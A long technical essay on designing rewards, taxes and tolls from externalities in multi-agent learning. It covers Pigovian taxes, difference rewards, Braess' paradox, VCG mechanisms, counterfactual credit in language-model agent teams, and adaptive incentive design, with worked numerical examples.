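The plus sign is probably a slip. In an appendix, Hua and colleagues set the tax rate for an agent with a negative externality at E_i divided by r_i. Multiplying this rate by the reward gives a tax of E_i, which they take away from the agent. However, *Learning Optimal "Pigovian Tax" in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), a three-page conference abstract, has the same definition with the same sign, and the sign remained in the full paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It does not affect their experiments, because a separate program learns the tax rates by trial and error and never computes E_i.

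### Why the harm must be twice the gain

With the sign corrected, whether the charge works depends on how g and h compare. An agent that departs from the best plan gains g and pays E_i = h − g, so its net gain is

g − (h − g) = 2g − h

The charge therefore removes the temptation only if h is at least 2g. When h equals 2g, the agent is indifferent, as with the factories on the river, where the harm is 8 and the gain is 4. The charge fails in the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 5 for a lone defector, where h is 3 and 2g is 4. It also fails in the earlier case where agent 1 beats a nearer agent to an apple, gaining 0.7 while the other loses 0.9. The charge would be 0.2, so agent 1 would still gain 0.5 by taking the apple.

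The charge fails the test in Hua and colleagues' appendix, which requires an agent's reward for departing from the plan, plus the correction, to be less than its reward for following the plan. If the correction is −E_i, this requirement is equivalent to h > 2g. If the correction is +E_i, no tempting departure meets the requirement.

A charge equal to h works in all these cases because the agent's net gain is then g − h, which equals the change in welfare. Subtracting E_i gives the agent a different objective. In a one-step game where the others follow the plan, an agent paid r_i − E_i acts as if its reward were r_i + W, because Q∗ is a constant it cannot alter. W already includes r_i, so the agent counts its own reward twice and everyone else's once, and only a harm of more than twice its gain deters it.

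Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, studied this kind of reward in general. They add α times social welfare to each player's payoff and define the game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. To find it, they divide a player's gain from leaving the optimum by the resulting loss of welfare (g/E_i in the notation used here) and call the result the appeal factor of the departure. The optimum is a Nash equilibrium when α is at least as large as the appeal factor of every tempting departure. Subtracting E_i corresponds to an α of 1, so it makes the optimum an equilibrium when the largest appeal factor is 1 or less. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the factor is 2/1 = 2, so a charge of 2E_i would be just enough to leave the agent indifferent.

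Their results for standard games show how often an α of 1 is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma with n players, where cooperating costs a player c and gives each of the others b, the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 3 and c = 2, the level is 2 for two players and 1/2 for three. Subtracting E_i therefore fails with two players but works with three, because a third player increases the total harm a defector does to others without increasing what the defector gains.

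In a public goods game, players put money into a pot, and an authority multiplies the pot and shares it out equally. Suppose there are four players and the multiplier is 1.5. A player who keeps back one unit loses 0.375 from its share of the pot, for a net gain of 0.625, while the other three lose 1.125 between them. Welfare falls by 0.5, which is less than the player's gain, so a charge of that size would not stop anyone from keeping the money. With a multiplier of 2, the player gains 0.5 and welfare falls by 1, so a charge equal to the fall in welfare would be large enough to stop them.

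The condition can also be stated in terms of sharing rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, giving the rest to the others, such that cooperation is the dominant strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that keeps a share s gets 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 5s for defecting, so s can be at most 0.6. Against a defector, the limit is 0.8. Subtracting E_i gives an agent's own reward twice the weight of the other's, which is equivalent to keeping two thirds and so is above the 0.6 limit. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to Markov games. With n agents, this share is never below 1/n, because at 1/n all agents pursue the same total.

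### Agents that choose an amount

The charge does worse when an agent can depart from the plan by a little. The factory with smoky neighbours earns 10q − q², and welfare is 6q − q², which peaks at 9 when q is 3. The shortfall at any other output is

E = 9 − (6q − q²) = (q − 3)²

An owner who has to pay this charge makes four units, not three:

| Output q | Profit | Harm to neighbours | E | Profit minus E |
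|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 1 | 23 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 4 | 21 |

Near the best output, welfare is almost flat, so a small departure barely lowers it, even though the owner gains noticeably and the neighbours are noticeably harmed. Multiplying the charge moves output closer to the best level but never all the way there. At nine times E, the owner would still produce 3.2 units. Apt and Schäfer reach a similar conclusion for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce, and for the tragedy of the commons, where people overuse a shared resource. Both games have an infinite selfishness level, so no multiple of the welfare loss is large enough. If the owner instead received E as a bonus, as in the printed equation, profit plus E would be 4q + 9, and the owner would produce as much as the factory could make.

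Economists avoid the problem by basing the tax on the harm. In an example from CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, plantations sell bananas at $400 a ton and pollute water that fishermen depend on. The plantations produce 80,000 tons, but the efficient quantity is 38,000. At that quantity, an extra ton costs the plantations $295 and society $400, so the harm to the fishermen is $105. A tax of $105 per ton leads the plantations to stop at 38,000 tons. An extra ton is also worth $400 to its buyer, so producing it would leave total welfare almost unchanged. The shortfall from that ton is therefore close to zero, and a tax based on the shortfall would be too.

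### Holding everyone else to the plan

E_i is calculated as if the other agents took their best actions, whatever they actually do. In the prisoner's dilemma, E_i is 1 for defecting even if the other agent also defects. But defecting against a defector lowers the total from 5 to 2 and the other agent's reward by 4, not 3.

This choice has some precedent. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, a 2025 paper on tolls in congestion games, explains that the standard Pigouvian policy values externalities at the optimal state. It also describes an adaptive policy that values them at the current state, which requires a planner who can observe what every agent is doing. Under the adaptive policy, the best outcome is an equilibrium, but worse equilibria can also exist, and the agents may settle into one.

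Escape Room has an equilibrium of this kind, in which both agents stand still. If agent 1 went to the lever, it would lose 1 and agent 2 would gain nothing, so a payment based on current effects would be zero and agent 1 would stay put. When measured against the best plan, E_1 for standing still is 10. A charge of 10 would send agent 1 to the lever, and a similar charge would send agent 2 to the door. Assuming that the other agents follow the best plan is therefore an advantage in this game.

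It becomes a drawback when there is more than one best plan. The agents in Escape Room could swap places, with agent 2 at the lever and agent 1 at the door, and the total would still be 9. Suppose they do this while the planner measures them against the original plan. To find E_1, the planner pairs agent 1's actual action, going to the door, with agent 2's planned action, which is also going to the door. Nobody pulls the lever, so the total is −2 and E_1 is 11. For agent 2, the same method puts both agents at the lever and again gives 11. Each agent appears to have lowered the total by 11, even though together they achieved the highest total possible.

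The planner must also know the best plan and its value before it can compute E_i. In all but small games, finding that plan is the problem that the learning was meant to solve. Hua and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the ideal correction "cannot be obtained directly" and has to be approximated.

### What the shortfall can be used for

E_i is still a reasonable measure of how much the group loses when one agent leaves the best plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other agent's loss of 3 is what Buchanan and Stubblebine would call the harm, and it is the right basis for a charge. The shortfall of 1 is the inefficiency, which is what the two agents lose together, so they should spend at most 1 on preventing the defection, for example by paying for a monitor. A designer who spent 2 because the harm was 3 would leave the group worse off than the defection would have.

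The same slides present the measure as a form of credit assignment, or working out how much each agent's action contributed to the final result. E_i suits this purpose better than it suits taxation. A designer with many agents and a limited budget could use it to find the agents whose departures reduce the group's welfare most, provided the best plan is known and the other agents are following it. E_i covers only one departure at a time. When both agents defect, the total falls by 4, which is more than the sum of their separate effects (1 + 1).

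The size of a shortfall does not determine how hard it is to prevent. Willis and colleagues distinguish measures of how much welfare a group loses from measures of how hard it is to secure cooperation, and Apt and Schäfer prove that the two can vary independently. They construct a game for every combination of a positive selfishness level and a ratio above 1 between the best welfare and the welfare of the best equilibrium. The same is true when a single agent departs. An agent that gains 0.1 while the others lose 1.1 has an E_i of 1, and so does an agent that gains 50 while the others lose 51. A charge of 1 would deter the first agent, but the second would still gain 49 by departing.

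## The effect on everyone else, compared with a baseline

On the river and in the prisoner's dilemma, the charge that worked was the other agents' loss, with the departing agent's own gain left out. That loss is the agent's external effect with the sign reversed. To calculate it, we need a baseline action b_i to set against what agent i actually did. The baseline can be a particular action, such as cooperating, or it can be the agent's absence. For a single step, the external effect of agent i's action a_i is

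Ext_i = Σ_{j≠i} [ r_j(a_i, **a**_−i) − r_j(b_i, **a**_−i) ]

For each other agent j, the formula takes j's reward and subtracts the reward j would have received if agent i had taken the baseline action and everyone else had acted as they did. In the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation as the baseline, defecting has an external effect of −3 against a cooperator and −4 against a defector.

Unlike Hua and colleagues' shortfall, this measure does not require knowing the best joint plan, and it can be positive, as it is when an agent pulls the lever in Escape Room.

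### Why adding the effect aligns the reward

A reward is aligned if a change in the agent's own action raises it exactly when the change raises social welfare W. An agent's local reward plus its external effect is aligned, whatever the baseline, as long as the baseline does not depend on what the agent does. The proof takes one line of algebra:

r_i(**a**) + Ext_i = r_i(**a**) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(**a**) − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(b_i, **a**_−i) = W(**a**) − K_i

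Here K_i is the total the other agents would get under the baseline. It depends on b_i and the other agents' actions but not on a_i, so it stays the same when agent i switches actions. The agent's reward therefore changes by the same amount as W.

This is known as the Groves principle. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied how the head of a conglomerate can get the managers of its separate units to report honestly and decide well. The head could pay a wage only to managers who make the right decision, but would then need to know what the right decision was. Hua and colleagues' shortfall has the same problem. Profit-sharing doesn't require this knowledge, but one manager's mistake reduces everybody's pay. Groves found pay rules that lead managers to do what is best for the whole organisation without the head having to learn anything more.

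### One machine, three baselines

Suppose an agent can put a load of 0, 1 or 2 on a machine it shares with others. The agent gains 0, 5 or 8 respectively, and the others lose 0, 1 or 6 from the slowdown, so welfare is highest at load 1. The table shows the external effect under three baselines: the agent's absence, the action with the highest welfare (load 1), and the average of the three outcomes.

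| | Load 0 | Load 1 | Load 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own reward | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Cost to the others | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Social welfare W | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| External effect compared with absence | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| External effect compared with load 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| External effect compared with the average | 7/3 | 4/3 | −11/3 |
| Own reward plus effect, absence | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Own reward plus effect, load 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
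| Own reward plus effect, average | 7/3 | 19/3 | 13/3 |

In each of the last three rows, the agent gets 4 more for load 1 than for load 0, and 2 more than for load 2. Its incentives are therefore identical under all three baselines. But load 1 counts as a harm of 1 compared with the agent's absence, as no effect compared with the best action, and as a benefit of 4/3 compared with the average. The agent would owe 1, owe nothing or receive 4/3, depending on the baseline.

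The requirement that agents have the right incentives does not determine who is to blame or how much anyone owes. To answer those questions, a designer must choose a baseline for some other reason, such as a view about what the agent was entitled to do.

The baseline affects incentives if the agent can choose whether to join the scheme. If the baseline is the agent's absence, an agent with no use for the machine receives nothing when it joins but leaves the machine idle. If the baseline is the average, it receives 7/3 for doing the same, so the designer could expect many applicants who have no use for the machine.

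The proof also fails if the baseline moves with the agent's action. Suppose the designer compares each load with the load one step below it. The designer then charges the agent 1 for load 1 but only 5 for load 2, although the full harm of load 2 is 6. With the gains in the table, the agent still picks load 1. But if load 2 gained it 9.5, the agent would keep 4.5 after the charge, compared with 4 for load 1. It would choose load 2, although welfare would be 3.5 there and 4 at load 1.

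### The wonderful life utility

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, two researchers at NASA, reached the same formula through engineering. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they asked how to reward many learning programs, each controlling one part of a large system such as a constellation of satellites, so that the whole system does well. They wanted a method that did not require a detailed model of the system. Their "world utility" corresponds to W, although it can be any measure the designer supplies, and their "private utility" is an agent's reward.

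Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a system "factored" if every agent's reward is aligned in the sense above. It isn't enough for the agents' rewards to add up to W, since the two factories' rewards do so and both factories still overproduce. Giving every agent W itself as its reward does make the system factored. Wolpert and Tumer call this a team game. Their alternative is the wonderful life utility:

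WLU_i = W(**a**) − W(b_i, **a**_−i)

To compute the second term, the designer "clamps" the agent's action, replacing it with a fixed value, often zero. If zero stands for absence, WLU_i is the difference that the agent's existence makes to W. The name "wonderful life utility" comes from the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The system is factored for the same reason as before. The agent cannot change the second term, so any change in its action changes WLU_i and W by the same amount.

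Later researchers mostly call this quantity the difference reward. It equals the agent's own reward plus its external effect, minus r_i(b_i, **a**_−i), the reward the agent would have got under the baseline. The agent cannot change that last term either. On the shared machine, clamping to load 0 gives difference rewards of 0, 4 and 2, and clamping to load 1 gives −4, 0 and −2.

In a factored system, the best overall outcome is always a Nash equilibrium, so Wolpert and Tumer conclude that such a system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons. But there may be other equilibria. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that when every agent is doing its best, W is at a maximum only with respect to changes by one agent at a time. Difference rewards would therefore leave the two agents in Escape Room standing still, because neither can raise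 the total by moving alone.

### What the baseline does for learning

Even when a team game is already factored, subtracting a baseline helps agents learn from their rewards. Suppose there are 100 machines like the one above, each with one agent deciding its load, and 99 of the agents are still choosing at random between load 0 and load 1. Each of those 99 adds either 0 or 4 to welfare, so their total varies with a standard deviation of about 20. The last agent can raise W by 4 by choosing load 1 instead of load 0, but if its reward is W, that 4 is hard to detect among swings of 20. A difference reward cancels the effect of the other 99 machines, so the agent sees the 4 immediately.

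Wolpert and Tumer call this property learnability. In simplified notation, for a reward U and two possible actions a¹ and a²,

learnability = | E[U | a¹] − E[U | a²] | / √(average variance of U)

Learnability is how much the agent's own choice changes its reward, divided by how much the reward varies for other reasons. In the example, it is 4/20 = 0.2 for the team game. It has no upper limit for the difference reward, because that reward doesn't vary for any other reason.

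Tumer and Wolpert also looked for the baseline that maximizes learnability. Under some approximations, it is the average of W over the agent's possible actions, with the others' actions unchanged. They call the resulting reward the aristocrat utility. On the shared machine, if the three loads are weighted equally, average welfare is 2, so their aristocrat utilities are −2, 2 and 0. Computing the average can take a lot of work, so they also use the wonderful life utility, which needs only one comparison.

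One test of these rewards used a problem in which each agent controls one faulty measuring device and decides whether to include it in a group, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel out. With 100 agents, those trained on the aristocrat utility did best, and those trained on W had difficulty learning at all. A simple search that kept any improvement it found performed between the two. The gap between the aristocrat utility and the search grew with the number of agents, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000.

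The choice of clamping value can matter a good deal. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, simulated people who each choose three of four music formats and are happier when their friends choose the same ones. Clamping an agent to "no format" represents its absence, which seems the most natural baseline for assigning responsibility. This gives essentially the Groves mechanism, in which an agent's reward is its marginal contribution to the total. Clamping the agent to "all four formats" worked much better for learning, although both rewards are aligned. This is probably because someone with all four formats is closer to the real choices than someone with none, so the subtraction removes more of the noise.

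### Routing traffic through a network

Wolpert and Tumer's best-known test involved routers, which pass packets of data across a network. In shortest-path routing, each router sends its packets along whichever path is fastest for them, ignoring the delay they cause to other packets. This can lead to Braess' paradox, in which adding a link to the network slows down every packet.

An example with six travellers and two equally good routes illustrates Braess's paradox. When three take each route, every traveller's cost is 83. A new road then opens that joins the lower-cost half of one route to the lower-cost half of the other. In equilibrium, two travellers take the new road and two stay on each old route, and everyone's cost is 92. We can calculate from the example's cost formulas that if one of the two travellers on the new road went back to an old route, that traveller's cost would rise by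 1, to 93, and the combined cost of the other five would fall by 29. Taking the new road instead of an old route therefore has a private gain of 1 and an external effect of −29.

In the experiments, a learning program at each router used a version of the wonderful life utility, which compared the whole network's cost with what it would have been without any of the traffic going to the same destination. Wolpert and Tumer tested networks of five to eighteen routers and report that shortest-path routing cost up to 32% more per packet than the learning routers, though their table also contains a gap of 41% (8.35 against 5.93). In the 32% case, adding a link raised the cost under shortest-path routing from 8.07 to 10.40, while it was 7.88 with the learning routers. The learning routers almost always avoided this effect, known as Braess' paradox.

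In the main comparisons, though, a second algorithm that knew the load on every router made some of the learning routers' decisions, to stand in for a better learning method. Without that help, the learning routers did no better than shortest-path routing on one network and worse on the largest. The results are good evidence that the reward was the right one to pursue, but weaker evidence that simple learners could pursue it unaided.

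### Replaying the same moment with a different action

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened under the baseline. The routers could calculate this from a formula for the network's cost, but most environments have no such formula, so a designer has to rerun the situation with the action changed or train a program to predict the result.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, compared these options in a simulated wildfire that eight agents try to contain. The simulator can return to any moment and replay one step without a given agent's firefighting, using the same random events. The score measures how much burns, so lower is better:

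| What the agents learned from | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Own reward for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Team's reward, shared by all | 26.6% |
| Credit predicted by a trained program | 27.0% |

Moghaddasi trained eight groups of agents under each scheme, and the difference reward did better in every matched comparison. Both replays use the same random events, which reduces the variance of the measured credit. In a test under earlier rules, the variance was 934 times larger when Moghaddasi let the fire spread independently in each replay.

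The predicting program, usually called a critic, estimated something close to the aristocrat utility, which is the value of the agent's action minus the average value of all its actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. The four critics that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's results very well, but the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Most of the variation in the team's result comes from the fire itself, so a critic can predict the result accurately while learning little about what any one agent contributed. The alignment proof does not cover this kind of error because it assumes both terms of the difference are correct.

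### Teams of language models

When language-model agents communicate only in writing and a record contains everything they read, a designer can go back to any message, replace it and let the rest of the team continue. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called C3. C3 samples several alternative messages at one point, runs each to the end a few times, and compares each message's average result with a baseline, the average for the other messages. The baseline excludes the message being evaluated because a good result would otherwise raise the average it is compared with.

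Chen and colleagues trained a team of two agents on mathematics problems, one planning and one solving. On a standard set of 500 problems, the team got 82.8% right when trained with C3, 74.5% when every message in a run received the same score, and 69.3% when trained with a critic. Credit was harder to assign in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns into two halves and ranked the opening messages using each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent team but only 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the opening message had little effect on the result.

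Other researchers use an agent's absence as the baseline. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, reward a "Thinker" with the team's result minus the result when the "Solver" answers alone. They prove that this subtraction does not bias learning if the solo answer is independent of what the Thinker wrote, the same condition as in the alignment proof. They could not use this baseline for the Solver, because without it there is no answer to score. Compared with a shared reward, the method improved accuracy on the same kind of problems by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in their main comparison. Results on other problem sets were mixed. On one set, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5.

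Removing an agent also puts its teammates in an unfamiliar situation. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each examine part of an image and another combines their findings. When the researchers removed one agent's findings, the difference in reward partly measured how well the combining agent worked without them. Chen and colleagues show that this effect shifts the credit of every message the removed agent could have sent by the same amount, so the ranking of those messages does not change. But the size of the shift differs from agent to agent, so it can distort a comparison of which agent contributed more.

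Running so many alternatives takes computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists C3 as the only method in its collection that estimates counterfactual credit for single messages, and gives the computation needed for long records with many messages as C3's main limitation. For small teams, the amount of computation need not be prohibitive. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, C3 used 37% less text in training than the critic-based method because it regenerated only the messages that came after the one in question.

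### When only the agents know what they want

A designer who writes the agents' rewards already knows them. Wolpert and Tumer note that such a designer doesn't need mechanisms that elicit honesty, such as auctions. Those mechanisms are needed when agents act for different people and only those people know how much they value each outcome. Economists then apply the same idea using reported values instead of known rewards. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the principle as "charge each individual the cost to all others of his choice".

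 The other half of the principle is to pay the individual when the choice benefits the others.

In the one-shot Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Ng and colleagues build on, every agent reports a value v_i(x) for each option x. The mechanism picks the option x∗ with the highest reported total and charges agent i the Clarke payment:

p_i = max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x∗)

This is what the others could have had if the mechanism had left out agent i's preferences, minus what they actually get. It is agent i's external effect with the sign reversed, with the option the others would have chosen without agent i as the baseline.

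To see why honesty pays, subtract the payment from the agent's true value for the chosen option:

v_i(x∗) − p_i = [ v_i(x∗) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x∗) ] − max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x)

The agent's report cannot change the last term, so the agent wants the sum in brackets to be as large as possible. If the agent reports its true values, the mechanism chooses x∗ to maximise that sum. A false report can only lead the mechanism to maximise something else. This holds whatever the other agents report.

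The simplest case is William Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares it with two more obvious rules. If the winner pays nothing, everyone exaggerates, and if the winner pays its own bid, everyone bids less than the item is worth to them. If three bidders in Vickrey's auction value an item at 10, 7 and 4 and bid those amounts, the first wins and pays 7, which is what the second bidder loses by not getting the item. The first bidder would pay the same price if it bid 20, but if it bid 6 it would lose an item worth 10 that it could have bought for 7. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, report that Facebook used the general form of this mechanism to sell advertisements.

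All of this assumes that an agent's payoff is its value for the outcome minus what it pays, both measured in the same unit. Payments are essential because without them, if any of three or more options could win, the only rule that never rewards a false report is to let one agent dictate the result, a well-known theorem that Nisan proves.

On the shared machine, suppose the agent reports values of 0, 5 and 8 for loads 0, 1 and 2, and a single neighbour, who bears all the costs, reports 0, −1 and −6. The mechanism picks load 1. The agent pays 1, because the neighbour would have chosen load 0. The neighbour pays 3, because the agent would have chosen load 2 and gained 8 instead of 5. This leaves the neighbour with −4, which is better than the −6 it would get under load 2 if it reported no costs. Both have good reason to report honestly, yet the party that suffers the slowdown pays three times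 as much as the party that causes it. This is consistent with Coase's argument that harm is reciprocal.

### A buyer and a seller

Ng and colleagues give an example in which this baseline leads to even odder payments. A seller owns an item worth 6 to it, and a buyer values the item at 10 (the numbers are illustrative). A trade would raise welfare by 4, so the mechanism carries it out. The buyer pays the mechanism 6, the value of what the seller gives up. The seller pays nothing and receives nothing, so it loses an item worth 6. If the buyer valued the item at only 4, there would be no trade, and the seller would have to pay 4 to keep its own property, because the buyer would have taken it for free.

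The problem arises because the baseline ignores the seller's ownership. One remedy is to use no trade as the baseline, so that nobody pays anything unless the item changes hands. When the buyer values the item at 10, the buyer still pays 6, which is what the item is worth to the seller. The seller now receives 10, the trade's benefit to the buyer. Each gains 4 and neither can profit from a false report, but the mechanism collects only 6 and pays out 10, so it has to supply the other 4. In general, this subsidy equals the whole gain from the trade.

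The mechanism could instead buy the item from the seller, then auction it to the buyer and the seller. To be sure the seller agrees, it has to offer at least what the item is worth to the seller. If it pays 7, it gets back 6 when the buyer values the item at 10 and 4 when the buyer values it at 4, so it loses money either way.

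## The effect of a small change in what an agent does

A seller either sells an item or keeps it, but many agents choose an amount, such as how much to produce or how much traffic to send down a road. For these agents, we can ask how others' results change when the agent does slightly more. We don't need a baseline for this, because what others would get under a fixed baseline doesn't depend on how much the agent does.

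Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, define agent i's externality as

e_i(x) = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i

Here x_i is the amount agent i chooses, x is the list of everyone's amounts, ℓ_i is agent i's own cost and Φ is the social cost. The formula gives the marginal externality, which is the rise in social cost from a very small increase in x_i minus the rise in agent i's own cost. It is positive for a harm because it counts costs instead of rewards. Apart from the sign, it is the uncaptured effect of a very small change.

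The marginal externality e is 4 at every output for the factory that does 4 worth of harm per unit. If the harm is q², e is 2q. Unlike the slope of Hua and colleagues' shortfall, e is not zero at the best output, so a charge based on e can stop an owner from expanding past that point.

### A social cost that nobody in the model pays

Φ does not have to be the sum of the agents' costs. In one of Maheshwari and colleagues' examples, each energy user's cost g_i(x_i) depends only on that user's own consumption, and the social cost adds a public cost r(x) that depends on everyone's:

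Φ(x) = r(x) + Σ_i g_i(x_i)

The private costs cancel in the subtraction, so e_i is ∂r/∂x_i. The planner can compute it without knowing anything about the users' private costs.

Φ can also be the distance from a target the planner has picked, but the word "externality" then fits less well. Suppose a single agent has a cost of x² and the planner wants it to choose x = 3, so Φ is ½(x − 3)². At x = 3, the slope of Φ is 0 and the slope of the agent's cost is 6, so e is −6. A subsidy of 6 per unit leads the agent to choose 3. But this model has nobody else for the agent to help or harm, so e measures only a disagreement between the agent and the planner.

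### Six drivers and a shortcut

The earlier example of Braess' paradox, with six drivers and two routes, comes from Wolpert and Tumer. Each route has two links. When x drivers use a link, the cost to each of them is 10x on one link and 50 + x on the other. The 10x link comes first on one route and second on the other. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total cost is 83 (30 + 53). The new road costs 10 + x and joins the two 10x links, so a driver who takes it avoids both of the 50 + x links.

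The first driver to use this shortcut has a travel time of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. The two drivers left on that driver's old route save 1 each, because their second link is less crowded. The three on the other route now share their 10x link with a fourth driver and lose 10 each. The other five therefore have a net loss of 28. Drivers keep switching until they reach equilibrium, where everyone's travel time is 92.

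The marginal externality of using a link is the number of drivers on it multiplied by the rate at which each driver's delay rises with traffic. Wolpert and Tumer point out that routers that consider only their own packets can choose badly even when each sends an infinitesimal amount. Each router then adds only a tiny delay to any other packet, but it also adds only a tiny amount of traffic, so the harm per unit of traffic stays the same.

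The best arrangement is three drivers on each ordinary route and none on the shortcut. At that flow, the marginal externality is 3 × 10 = 30 on each 10x link, 3 × 1 = 3 on each 50 + x link and 0 on the empty new road. If the planner charges these amounts as tolls, the routes cost:

| | Travel cost | Tolls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route | 83 | 33 | 116 |
| Shortcut | 70 | 60 | 130 |

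Nobody takes the shortcut. (The 70 treats traffic as a continuous flow, so that one more traveller adds nothing noticeable to the load. A whole driver who switched would pay 81 plus 60 in tolls.)

### Moving the prices slowly

These tolls depend on the best flow, which the planner usually does not know. The flat tax on the factory that did q² worth of harm had the same problem. Maheshwari and colleagues solve it by letting the planner and the agents adjust to each other at different speeds.

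In each round, every agent moves a fraction γ of the way from its current action to the one that its learning rule recommends at the current prices. The planner computes each agent's marginal externality at the agents' current actions and moves that agent's price p_i a smaller fraction β of the way towards it:

new p_i = (1 − β) p_i + β e_i(x)

An agent pays p_i for each unit of x_i, or receives a subsidy if p_i is negative. In each round, the agents move a fraction γ of the way and the prices a fraction β. Both fractions shrink over time, but β shrinks faster, so the agents can learn as if prices were fixed and the planner can act as if the agents had already settled. For example, if γ is k^(−0.6) and β is k^(−0.9) in round k, then in round 100 the agents move about 6% of the way and the prices about 1.6%.

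A planner who set the tax equal to the current marginal harm in one step could fail to reach the right rate. The untaxed factory's marginal harm is 10, and a tax of 10 would shut it down. Its marginal harm would then drop to zero, so the planner would remove the tax and the cycle would repeat. If the planner moves the tax only a tenth of the way toward the current marginal harm each time, it goes from 0 to 1, 1.8, 2.44 and eventually 5, the right rate.

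The next table shows the same tenth applied to the road network, starting with no tolls and letting the drivers settle after every update. Traffic is modeled as a flow, so fractions of a driver are possible.

| Updates | Extra toll for the shortcut | Drivers using it | Average travel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 92 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.38 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.89 | 85.9 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 0.50 | 84.4 |
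| 4 | 11.8 | 0.18 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 0 | 83 |

The extra toll keeps rising towards 27, the difference between 60 and 33, but nobody changes route after the fifth update.

### Why the prices can settle only at the best outcome

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if the prices and the actions both stop changing, the social cost is as low as possible. The proof combines two conditions. If an agent has settled on an amount inside its permitted range, a small change would not lower its total cost:

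∂ℓ_i/∂x_i + p_i = 0

If its price has stopped moving, the price equals the marginal externality:

p_i = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i

Substituting the second equation into the first gives ∂Φ/∂x_i = 0 for every agent. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that Φ is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, so its slopes are all zero only at its lowest point. If some agents are at the edge of their range, inequalities replace the equations, but the argument is otherwise the same.

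They also assume that each set of prices leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium, which varies smoothly enough with the prices. If the agents' amounts are bounded, a standard fixed-point theorem then shows that prices with this property exist. Only one set of prices can have it, because any such prices lead to the same best outcome and must equal the marginal externalities there.

### Whether the prices get there

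The theorem describes where the process can stop, but the process may never stop. Suppose agents 1 and 2 choose amounts x_1 and x_2, which can be negative, and agent i has a cost of ½x_i² + 2x_1x_2. The planner wants both amounts to be zero, so Φ is ½x_1² + ½x_2², and the right prices are zero. If the prices start at 0.1 for agent 1 and −0.1 for agent 2, then in the only equilibrium agent 1 chooses 0.1 and agent 2 chooses −0.1. The marginal externalities there are 0.2 and −0.2, so the planner moves both prices further from zero.

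Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point for a class of games with quadratic costs, but their conditions exclude this example. To meet them, the coefficient of 2 would have to be below 1, so that each agent's cost depended more on its own amount than on the other's. For road networks, they prove convergence only from tolls and flows close to the right ones, and only if drivers use every route that is among the cheapest at the final tolls. The six-driver network meets this last condition. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), an earlier version of the work, also covers Cournot competition, where Apt and Schäfer found that no multiple of the welfare loss was a large enough charge.

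The agents' learning must also lead to the equilibrium whenever prices are held fixed. Maheshwari and colleagues make this substantial assumption and leave the choice of learning rule open. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) studies travellers who learn only from their own trips. In its two-route example, a fixed toll brings patient travellers to the best flow and cuts total travel time from 1/2 to 7/16. But if travellers value the next trip at less than a third of the current one, their best policy is to use the untolled route forever, which leaves the congestible route empty.

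### Two identical roads

In many earlier schemes, the planner estimated how changing each price would affect the social cost, then moved the prices in whichever direction reduced that cost. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example in which this method gets stuck. One unit of traffic divides between two identical roads, and the cost of each road equals the traffic on it. Total cost is lowest, at 1/2, when the traffic splits evenly, which happens whenever the tolls are equal.

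If the tolls differ by more than 1, all the traffic takes the road with the lower toll and the total cost is 1. A slightly different toll would not change anyone's route, so the planner estimates a slope of zero and leaves the tolls unchanged.

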